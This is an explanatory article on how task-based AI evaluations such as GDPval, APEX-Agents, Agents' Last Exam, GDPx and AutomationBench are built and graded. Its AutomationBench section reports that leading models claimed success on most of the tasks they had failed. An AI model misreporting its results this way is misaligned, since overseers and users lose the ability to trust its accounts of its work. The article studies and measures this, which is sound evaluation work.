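# Task-specific evaluation of AI models: how tests of real work are made, and who makes them

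## What is a task-specific evaluation, and how does it differ from a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI models on equal terms. Its makers write or collect the tasks, decide what counts as a correct answer, run each model on them, and publish the share it got right, usually as a single percentage. A headline score is a single number used to rank models, taken from one benchmark or combined from several.

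A task-specific evaluation tests whether a model can complete a defined piece of work, such as a tax return, a floor plan or a research chart, to a stated standard, normally the one that a paying client or employer would accept. The finished product, such as a spreadsheet, memo, drawing or program, is called the deliverable. The results must also be detailed enough for a reader to see where the model fell short. Without that detail, the same tasks produce only a headline score, as when the results for two hundred legal memos are reported only as "71%".

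Early tests of language models looked like exams. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions across dozens of subjects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to reach saturation within one to three years, when scores are too high to separate models. Test makers moved on to more applied work. SWE-bench, which a Princeton group presented in 2024, contains 2,294 real problems from public code repositories for the model to fix. According to the vendor blog Digital Applied (2026), a subset of 500 problems that humans had checked, SWE-bench Verified, became the industry's usual headline number, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 95% on it by June 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) traces the next steps, through SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software projects with real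 payouts, to GDPval, whose tasks from 44 occupations require complete documents or other products, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

### How a merged score is made

Benchmarks change quickly, so it is hard to compare models over several years because old and new models often have scores on different tests. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to allow such comparisons. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index combines results from 59 benchmarks for 264 models. It puts tests as varied as chess puzzles, MMLU, SWE-bench Verified, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which is made of freelance projects, into the same number. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions.

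Each model gets one value for capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which describes how steeply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that ties them together:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. These values are fitted to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, and warns that a value is meaningful only in comparison with another.

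A single capability value can hide differences between subjects, as an example with invented numbers shows. One benchmark tests mathematics and another tests software, both with difficulty 150 and slope 0.1. Model A scores 88% in mathematics and 50% in software. Its capability would be 170 based on mathematics alone and 150 based on software alone. But the formula gives each model only one value, and the one with the smallest squared error is 158, which predicts 69% on both benchmarks. Model B, which actually scores 69% on both, also gets 158.

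Epoch AI accepts this loss because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated). The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The index is therefore a decent first guess at how a model will do on an unfamiliar task, but it is probably a poorer guide for choosing between two leading models, whose general scores are close together.

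GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in 2026, is an example. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranked it first on the general index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and then gave separate scores by field. To calculate these, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates each model's capability using only its results in that field, such as mathematics or software. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company that chose between the two by the general index would have picked the model that did worse on software.

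Gaps of two or three points are somewhat unreliable, though, because Epoch's 90% intervals for leading models from late 2024 and early 2025 are roughly three to five points wide. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rises by 14 points a year, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. Scores also change as new results enter the fit. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 166 for Fable 5.1, the same score Astra had when it led.

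Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the software strength in most generations of Anthropic's models, while the weakness in mathematics may be fading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also found uneven performance in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, but called it bad at software engineering.

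Even a score for one field combines different skills. Artificial Analysis (2026), a commercial tester, rated GPT-6 Astra about 90 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of long office assignments. (Elo ratings, also used in chess, are based on head-to-head results.) Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse, which would matter to a consultant who needs slides for a client. The firm also offers combined scores for single professions, such as law or healthcare, which fall between a general benchmark score and a task-specific evaluation. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the firm weights each capability in these scores by how often it comes up in real tasks in the field.

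### What changes when the test is a piece of work

The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the platform Upwork, whereas exam questions are written only for the exam. For APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers created tasks that resemble their own work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared these two tests with GDPval and judged the Remote Labor Index somewhat more realistic than the others because it uses real projects.

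An exam question also contains all the information needed to answer it, which is rarely true of a junior analyst's assignments. In one APEX-Agents task, the model must calculate the present value of payments to shareholders if a company becomes a real-estate investment trust. It has to find the relevant documents on a drive that also holds files on unrelated companies and projects. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the necessary files. Brand and Burnham consider this less of a problem for the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers normally start a project with little background.

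To do work of this kind, the model has to run as an agent, which means it works in steps and uses tools such as a browser, a file system or a code interpreter. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory is called the scaffold, and a different scaffold can change the results a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar game-like environments with a standard scaffold that let the model carry its own notes forward, and 99.9% with another scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher figure. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through tools, time, budget and instructions.

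The output is also different. Graders receive a spreadsheet or an animated 3D model of a pair of earbuds, and there is no answer key for work like the 3D model. Some test makers therefore write a rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance. Work that meets every criterion earns a full pass; otherwise it may get partial credit for the criteria it does meet. Because marking is slow, some testers give the rubric to an automated judge, an AI model that grades another model's work, as Mercor does for APEX-Agents. On the Remote Labor Index, human experts decide whether the AI's deliverable is at least as good as the freelancer's.

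The ECI reflects how hard tasks are for AI models on average, not for people, and a task that models fail may be easy for a person. For work tests, one can at least state how long the job takes a person. Brand and Burnham give averages of 29 hours for the Remote Labor Index, 7 for GDPval and 2 for APEX-Agents.

A task-specific evaluation can also describe what went wrong. A model that meets two-thirds of a rubric may have missed the font size or the company's debts, and the percentage would be the same. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch's own office in October 2026. Yet a month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the two newer models at the top of the ECI did not meet the standard for an employee. To act on either result, a manager has to know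 which part of the work was missing.

Once tasks are public, developers can train models on them, so test makers often rely on held-out tasks, which they keep private. The Remote Labor Index has 10 public tasks out of 240, GDPval has 220 out of 1,320, and all 480 APEX-Agents tasks are public. Keeping more tasks private leaves outsiders less able to check how and where a model failed.

### Who needs the detail

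A buyer choosing a model needs price and quality results for the firm's own jobs. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* concludes that one model can be called cheaper than the other only for a specific job, because the cost per task depends on the prompt, the effort setting and the scaffold.

Someone planning a career wants to know which parts of an occupation a model can take over and how much of the working week those parts fill. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes the newest Claude model as often expert but "jagged", because it still falls well behind people in important areas of many tasks. Mollick adds that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs, so even a perfect record on computer work would only partly show how much of an occupation a model can take over.

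A government watching the labour market has to look across the whole economy, and averages don't help it much in deciding where to spend retraining money. Yong Suk Lee (2026), in *Position*, counts AI's uneven effects across tasks, occupations, firms and regions among the main obstacles to predicting its impact on labour. The government's needs also differ from those of people who follow the technology. OpenAI chose GDPval's industries by their share of US GDP. Kan and colleagues call that a mistake and leave government and real estate out of GDPx, arguing that the best models will matter most in fields such as chip design and finance. They may well be right for tracking the frontier, but a labour ministry also needs to cover workers such as estate agents.

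The general score is nearly useless to a safety team judging risk. The ECI's pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to produce a separate cyber score. Developers also judge dangerous abilities field by field. For example, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

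### Ability, use and productivity

People often confuse what a model can do with what it does in use and how it affects productivity. Yong Suk Lee defines capability as the tasks that AI systems can perform at a given quality and cost, and realised use as the tasks that they perform in practice. Costs, missing data, company rules, managers' beliefs and workers' reluctance can all keep realised use well below capability. Suppose that a model can prepare a sound tax return. One accounting firm forbids its staff to upload clients' records, so the model prepares no returns there. Another firm uses it every day, but its accountants spend the hours they save on checking the results. The model has the same capability at both firms, but only the second uses it, and neither has become more productive.

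Both headline scores and detailed work tests provide evidence about what models can do, while researchers use surveys and logs to study how people use them. For example, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. That finding is evidence about people's habits, but it is little evidence of whether the resulting work was good.

Productivity is the easiest of the three to misjudge from a test. OpenAI found that models complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts, but it notes that these figures cover only computing time and fees, not the hours people spend supervising the model, asking for another attempt and fitting the result into their work. Brand and Burnham expect checking to take up a larger share of the working day as models take over more of the execution. Measuring the net effect requires comparing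 workers with and without the tool. Lee cites such evidence from customer support, where the gains went mainly to less experienced staff. He considers these studies credible about the workplaces they cover but of limited help in predicting how AI will spread or affect the wider labour market.

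## How is a test built out of real work?

To turn a job into a test, someone has to choose a field of work, pick tasks from it, write a brief for each task, gather the files, define good work, get other professionals to review the result, and decide how many tasks to publish. Each decision affects what the final score means. OpenAI's GDPval is the best-documented example, because the paper *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly every step of the test's construction. APEX-Agents, Agents' Last Exam and GDPx depart from its method at different steps, and each departure has a drawback.

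### Choosing the field of work

OpenAI used US economic statistics to choose which occupations to test. It took every sector that contributed more than 5% of GDP in the second quarter of 2024, which gave nine: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information. It then chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, except in retail, which supplied only four, for a total of 44. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

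To decide which occupations are mostly digital, the team used O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. O*NET lists the tasks in each occupation and rates how frequent, important and relevant each task is. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled every task as digital or not. The team put the three ratings on a common scale and averaged them to give each task a weight, and then calculated:

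digital share = total weight of digital tasks / total weight of all tasks

An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total task weight. For example, a hypothetical occupation with two digital tasks weighted 0.9 and 0.6 and one physical task weighted 0.8 has a digital share of 1.5 / 2.3, or 65%. It qualifies, although about a third of its work by weight is physical.

This explains why the list OpenAI published includes some surprising occupations, such as registered nurses, recreation workers and shipping clerks. GDPval contains no physical tasks, so a high score for nursing covers only the work that nurses do at a computer, such as writing a care plan, and not looking after patients.

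The test also uses economic data only to choose occupations, not to weight them. Every occupation has 30 tasks, so film and video editors count as much towards the overall score as software developers. Despite the test's name, a score of 80% doesn't mean that a model could produce 80% of any output counted in the national accounts.

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, also used the official US classification of occupations but deliberately ignored economic size. The team grouped occupations that use software in similar ways and excluded sectors whose core work is not digital, which left 55 subfields in 13 industries. The team aimed mainly for breadth. When they mapped 16 earlier benchmarks onto the same scheme, 13 of the 55 subfields had no coverage.

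Kan and colleagues object to both approaches. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven across the economy and will become more so, and that many tasks already don't justify the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2. GDPx therefore covers only eleven fields, where they expect the best models' extra ability to be worth paying for: chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, quantitative trading, law, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (AI's ability to help build better AI).

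If a cheap model already handles a task well, the task can't separate two expensive ones, and a test full of such tasks soon stops being informative about the frontier. But the GDPx list depends on its makers' judgement of where AI is heading. If the best models turned out to be very valuable in, say, government casework, GDPx would not detect it. Whether a task justifies an expensive model also depends on how badly the cheaper ones do it, which someone has to measure first. GDPval's selection rule has the advantage that outsiders can largely reproduce it from public data.

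The objection also applies more to GDPval than to Agents' Last Exam, which uses the occupational classification for breadth and doesn't rank fields by their share of GDP. The lists overlap more than you might expect from the dispute, since GDPval also includes software developers, lawyers and financial analysts. The real disagreement is about whether we learn anything useful about a frontier model by testing it on the other 40 or so occupations.

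### Picking the tasks

OpenAI recruited people with at least four years' professional experience in the work, and 14 years on average. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten contributed tasks to the full set. The experts created tasks from real work, and each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the expert's own deliverable. Brand and Burnham describe a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The model receives the request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and returns a spreadsheet.

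The experts matched their requests to the O*NET task lists, which shows how much of each occupation GDPval covers. The 220 public tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities, such as analysing data, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks it lists for these occupations (14%). The experts based the tasks on work they considered representative rather than drawing them at random from records of what people did in a given month, so a weekly chore and a once-a-year project can count equally.

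The main text of the GDPval paper gives an average of seven hours per task, while the appendix gives 9.5 hours for the public tasks and 8.6 for the full set. The full set's median of four hours is probably more useful, because a few very long tasks, including one of 605 hours, pull the average up. At the median wage for the occupation, the typical task is worth about $147, and the most valuable is worth $32,000.

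Agents' Last Exam tests longer work, using past projects that took contributors days or weeks. More than 250 experts helped to develop it. Sun and colleagues reject tasks that amount to a single action, such as applying a colour filter to a video. Moving a running cheetah into footage of a race is acceptable, because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out frame by frame, combine the two videos and match their colours. The pool has 1,490 tasks, 960 from outside submissions and 530 from commissions. Some are the same procedure with different input data, so the number of distinct jobs may be smaller.

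### Writing the brief and gathering the files

A GDPval brief contains everything that another member of the profession would need. Reviewers judged 89% of the briefs to be well specified and 8% to be underspecified. Complete instructions make the test fairer, since nobody can blame a poor result on a vague request. But they also remove a part of most professional jobs, which is finding out what the client or manager wants.

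Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the briefs to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter briefs left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders then marked the work of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It did worse than with the full briefs, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This is decent evidence that complete briefs raise scores, but the experiment covered only one model, which is now old, and used an earlier version of the task set, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for current models.

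GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. This is a serious omission for some of its occupations. Estate agents, sales managers and police supervisors presumably spend much of their week talking to people. Neither GDPval nor APEX-Agents lets the model revise a draft after feedback, as most employees would.

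For APEX-Agents, Mercor made the files more realistic by mixing the ones the model needs with duplicates, half-finished projects and material about other clients. One task asks whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The files for this task include the facts of the breach and articles on the GDPR, but also documents on an unrelated client and on privacy laws from outside the EU. A model that relies on the wrong law or the wrong client's files will fail the task.

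This tests a skill that GDPval mostly ignores, although Brand and Burnham say they can't judge how realistic the artificial mess is. The instructions are still complete, so the model has to search for information but doesn't have to work out what the task is. About 90% of the tasks ask for a written answer rather than a finished file. APEX-Agents therefore has more realistic surroundings than GDPval but less realistic output, since bankers and consultants are usually paid to produce financial models and slides.

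In Agents' Last Exam, the agent works on a remote computer with professional software installed. It can read the input files and save its work in an output folder, but it can't see the folder containing the reference solution. Many tasks require it to operate programs with a mouse and keyboard as well as write code. This is closer to how an engineer or video editor works, but each task needs its own software and marking program, so engineers have to build and try out every task.

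### Setting the standard and reviewing the tasks

In GDPval, other experts from the same occupation compare the model's deliverable with the one the professional produced, without being told which is which, and decide whether the model's is better, as good or worse. APEX-Agents uses a rubric of facts that a correct answer should contain. Agents' Last Exam mostly uses programs that compare the agent's files with an expert's reference solution, or check them against a rubric, and give a score between 0 and 1.

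The choice of standard affects which tasks a test can include. Sun and colleagues admit only work that they can check objectively. They would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because there is no single result to compare it with, but accept a request to reproduce an existing game with a particular tool, because a program can compare the maps, characters and events in the two versions. Reproducing a game is much easier to mark, but it requires technical skill and almost none of the invention that a studio pays a designer for. GDPval can include more open-ended work because experts judge it, though each comparison takes an expert over an hour.

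Tasks in both tests went through several rounds of review. At OpenAI, AI models first looked for obvious faults, such as missing files or a task that seemed to take only five minutes, and the task's writer could accept or ignore their comments. A general reviewer then checked that the task met the project's requirements. Next, someone from the occupation checked that the task was typical of the work and that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task met the team's standards. Each task received at least three human reviews, and five on average.

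In Agents' Last Exam, the organisers first give each proposed task a verdict like those of an academic conference, from "major revision" to "strong accept". After engineers have built and tested the task, a committee of experts checks that the reference solution is correct and that the pass mark is neither impossible to reach nor too generous. When the paper came out, 323 of the 1,490 tasks had not yet had this final check.

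Reviews of this kind are good at catching missing files and impossible requests, but probably less good at correcting a mistaken idea of typical work that writers and reviewers share. OpenAI drew most of its reviewers from its best task writers. The experts rated the tasks 4.4 out of 5 for how representative they were, which is encouraging, but people who chose and edited the tasks are not the most independent judges of the selection.

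### Deciding what to publish

OpenAI released five tasks from each occupation and kept the other 25 private. Agents' Last Exam has published only 150 tasks, and its organisers plan to move private tasks into the public set from time to time and retire old ones. Mercor published everything, so it has no unseen tasks to check whether a model does well only because it was trained on the public ones.

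Keeping tasks private makes a score more trustworthy only if the score is based on those tasks. The GDPval results at release were for the 220 public tasks, which did no harm then because nobody outside the project had seen them. But models trained since then could have been trained on those tasks. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI reported that further training of an experimental version of GPT-5 improved its GDPval performance. Results for the 1,100 private tasks would be useful alongside the public ones, because a large gap between the two could mean that a model had been trained on the public tasks.

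### Can AI models write the test?

Recruiting experts and reviewing their work is slow and expensive, and the tasks may be out of date within a year or two. In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, written for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) tried giving almost all of this work to AI models. They started with all 2,058 core tasks that O*NET lists for 123 occupations in business and finance, computing and mathematics, and management. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, decided what materials and tools an exam for each task would need and whether a practical remote exam was feasible. The researchers kept only the 149 tasks (7%) that required nothing beyond text and data.

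A model then wrote each exam in six steps:

1. It described the purpose and structure of the exam for the examiner.
2. It wrote the candidate's instructions.
3. It invented the materials, such as the contents of a data file.
4. It specified the format of the answers.
5. It produced an answer key and a marking guide.
6. It wrote a program to mark the answers automatically.

The same model also checked its own exam. The answer key had to score at least 99% when the marking program graded it, and the exam had to make sense as a whole and not depend on invented websites or missing images. Claude's exams passed these checks for 83% of the tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 78%, and OpenAI's o3's for 16%. The authors had developed the process with Claude, which probably helped it. One of o3's rejected exams was supposed to test whether a programmer could correct errors in software, but candidates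 only had to report whether their own program had passed.

The main advantage is that researchers can produce new exams quickly and cheaply whenever models improve. Because they start from every task in an occupation, they also have less room to pick convenient examples. In the Brookings test, models released in 2024 averaged 40.5% and those from 2025 averaged 66.5%, which shows that even simple exams can track progress.

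The exams, however, leave out 93% of the listed tasks, including anything that requires a slide deck, a drawing or a web search. No person has taken the exams, so we don't know whether the best median score, 79%, is better or worse than a competent employee's would be.

It is also hard to tell a difficult task from a bad exam. The set includes two similar tasks for online merchants. Models averaged 81% on calculating subtotals, taxes and shipping costs, but only 12.9% on calculating revenue, sales and expenses. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler interpret the low score as weakness in precise calculation. That may be right, but a faulty answer key could produce the same result, and they accept that some errors remain in the exams.

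The evidence is mixed on whether models do best on exams they wrote themselves. On 13 tasks for which all three models had produced valid exams, o3 scored 43% on its own exams, against 26% for Claude and 21% for Gemini, but it also scored slightly higher than Claude on Claude's exams. The method looks like a promising, cheap way to follow trends but a poor basis for deciding whether a model can do a particular job.

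### Typical tasks or difficult ones?

A test meant to represent ordinary work can become too easy within months. When GDPval came out in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, produced deliverables as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their success rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. The leading models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale but did much worse in some other sectors.

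By February 2026, Brand and Burnham put the top score at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The newest score of this kind seems to be from April 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version meant for harder problems, scored 82.3%, slightly less than the standard version, so differences of this size between leading models probably don't mean much.

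After that, OpenAI's announcements largely drop the comparison with people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) used Artificial Analysis's version of the test, GDPval-AA, which compares models with one another and reports Elo ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 1,760. By the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 should win about 52% of their comparisons, but the ratings don't show how often either model would match a professional. In October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that the GPT-6 Astra announcement contained no GDPval score, although Artificial Analysis was still running the tasks.

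Patwardhan and colleagues argued that GDPval has no upper limit, because output from stronger models could eventually replace the human deliverables as the standard. That change would keep the test useful for ranking models, but it would give up the comparison with professionals, which was the most interesting thing about GDPval.

Other test makers avoid early saturation by choosing harder work or marking it more strictly. The table compares the five tests. The last column contains different kinds of score, so the percentages are not comparable. Newer models may also have exceeded the older figures.

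| Test | Basis for choosing fields | Task writers | Number of tasks | Top score at the date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Sectors above 5% of US GDP, then occupations by total wages | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | 1,320 (220 public) | 84.9% wins or ties with a professional, April 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Three highly paid professions | Bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers | 480 (all public) | 30%, February 2026 |
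| Agents' Last Exam | Occupations grouped by how they use software | Experts in 55 subfields | 1,490 (150 public) | 53.6%, July 2026 |
| GDPx | Fields where frontier models are expected to matter most | 14 specialised data partners | 206 | 19.3%, November 2026 |
| Brookings exams | Text-only tasks in three groups of occupations | AI models | 149 | Median of 79%, 2025 |

APEX-Agents used AI models to help make its tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham consider it unclear how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work. To see why this matters, suppose that lawyers write 1,000 typical tasks, the best available model passes 700, and the test makers keep only the 300 it failed. A year later, a new model passes 90 of those 300 and scores 30%. If it can also do the 700 discarded tasks, it would pass 79% of the original set. Someone who read only the published score would badly underestimate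 how much of a lawyer's ordinary work the model can do.

This kind of selection can also distort rankings. Suppose a second model also passes 700 of the original 1,000 tasks, but its failures are unrelated to the first model's. It would pass about 210 of the 300 selected tasks and score 70%, while the first model would score zero, although the two are equally good on the full set. In practice, models tend to fail on similar tasks, so the effect would be smaller. Still, it helps to know which model the test makers used to choose the hard tasks.

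Judged by scores, GDPx is the most difficult of the five tests. On its release on 1 November 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored just 12%. By 26 November, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. The best model from any other company was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth place with 10.9%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Neon with 10.1%. Refusals on safety grounds lower some of these scores. Strict marking also lowers them, because tasks in law and finance normally earn nothing without a full pass. A model with a low score can therefore have done a lot of useful but incomplete work.

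Kan and colleagues see the low scores as the test's main strength because they leave plenty of room to distinguish future models. That seems right in the long run, but 206 tasks are not many for close comparisons. If every task were simply pass or fail, a score of 19.3% would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, nearly as large as Astra's lead over Fable 5.2. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests because both models attempt the same tasks. Scores for single fields are even less precise, since each of the eleven fields has only about 19 tasks on average.

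Agents' Last Exam deals with the problem differently, by sorting its tasks into tiers of difficulty. At publication, the strongest agent, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored below 50% on the easiest tier and below 10% on the hardest. The main combinations of model and scaffold averaged a full-pass rate below 1% on the hardest tier. However, developers mostly quote the overall score. OpenAI reported 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the text of its July announcement (and 52.7% in a table on the same page), compared with 40.5% for Claude Fable 5.

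By November, the published figures had become less informative. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reported only that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, whose result excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced it. An employer can't tell from a lead in points how much of the work either model completes, or whether the gains came on easy or hard tasks.

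Reporting results for each tier would partly answer that question, and would let a test include ordinary work without losing the tasks that separate the best models. But even the easier tasks in Agents' Last Exam come from projects substantial enough for a professional to submit. They are a poor guide to jobs that take an hour or two, which make up a good part of GDPval and probably of most people's working week.

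## How is work with no single right answer graded?

Two good lawyers with the same facts will write different briefs, and both may serve the client well, so there is no answer key to mark them against. Test makers grade such work in four main ways. They have a program check what the work changed, ask experts to compare it with a professional's version, have people mark it against a rubric, or give the rubric to an automated judge. These methods can give very different results. In one experiment, an automated judge accepted almost three times as much of a model's work as human graders did.

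### Checking the result with a program

A program can grade a messy assignment if the result has a definite correct state, such as an updated customer record. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes a test of this kind from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, and take place in simulated versions of 47 applications. The agent gets one instruction and works alone. When it stops, the program checks only the data in the applications, not the agent's final message or the steps it took.

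Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which an agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right teams. Two other customers have nearly the same name, a spreadsheet contains an old and a new exchange rate, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email. The grading program makes six checks. Three confirm that the agent updated the right deal and sent the correct details to the executive and support-escalation teams. The other three confirm that it did not notify three other teams, so an agent can't pass by emailing everybody.

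This method is cheap and repeatable, and a model's confident claims don't affect its grade. In April 2026, leading models usually reported success when they had failed a task. Shepard and Salimans found that Anthropic's Claude Opus did so in 72% of its failures, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. At the time, the best model passed 9.9% of the tasks. On Zapier's current leaderboard, the top score ranges from 39% in human resources to 68% in operations.

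The main drawback is that the program can check only what the task makes the agent record. If the agent assesses a sales lead, it enters a score or sends the lead to a queue, and the program checks that action. The program can't evaluate the reasoning behind the score or the tone of an email to an angry customer. Because it looks for exact text, it may also reject harmless rewording. It catches only the mistakes the test's writers thought of, so an agent that deletes an unrelated record could still pass if no check covers that record.

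Zapier used AI models to write the tasks, and its staff inspected only samples by hand. To check the tasks were possible, they gave models hints about which functions to use, and even small models then scored around 80–100%. These scores are good evidence that most of the tasks can be done, but weaker evidence that the checks match what a manager would want.

### Comparing the work with a professional's

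GDPval has experts from the relevant occupation grade work such as legal briefs and nursing care plans by blind comparison and explain each ranking in writing. For the first results, OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks and had three experts grade every attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which at over an hour each would take one person about a year of full-time work.

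Experts can take account of things that nobody thought to list, such as a confusing layout, but they often disagree. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work:

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

If one expert prefers the model's work and the other calls it a tie, their agreement counts as 50%. Agreement averaged 71% between two experts and 66% between an expert and OpenAI's automated grader, which used GPT-5.

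The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because graders who tossed a coin between the two deliverables would reach 50% agreement, and graders who chose at random among win, loss and tie would reach 56%. The automated grader exceeded those baselines by only about two-thirds to three-quarters as much as a second expert would. The experts weren't very far above chance either. That needn't mean they were careless, since a choice between two equally good documents is close to a coin toss. Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence of which deliverable is better, though an average over hundreds of comparisons can still be reliable.

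The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok, from xAI, sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders who guessed that a document came from an AI model may have marked it differently. The automated grader agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required internet access or programming languages other than Python.

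A comparison also depends heavily on the quality of the professional's version. If that version is mediocre, a model can match it with mediocre work, and if both contain the same mistake, the ranking may not reveal it. Even if graders prefer one deliverable, a client might not accept it.

### The Remote Labor Index

Graders for the Remote Labor Index judge directly whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the index mainly from past freelance jobs. Most of the material came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, who usually received $15 to $200 per project (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The team began with 550 projects and kept 240, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. It left out jobs that involve teamwork or conversations with the client, and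 jobs whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

The original work took 29 hours and cost $633 on average. A few large projects pull up both figures, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's own deliverable, which serves as the standard. Three graders separately give the AI's version one of three marks:

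1. It is worse than the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a client would accept it.
3. It is acceptable and better overall than the freelancer's.

The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects with a mark of 2 or 3. The graders know which version is the reference, so any prejudice for or against AI could affect the result.

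Graders take 11 minutes on average, with a limit of 20, to evaluate a project that took days. Many early failures were quick to spot. Some agents delivered corrupted files, and one video lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. In roughly 400 early evaluations, 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. Some had more than one of these problems.

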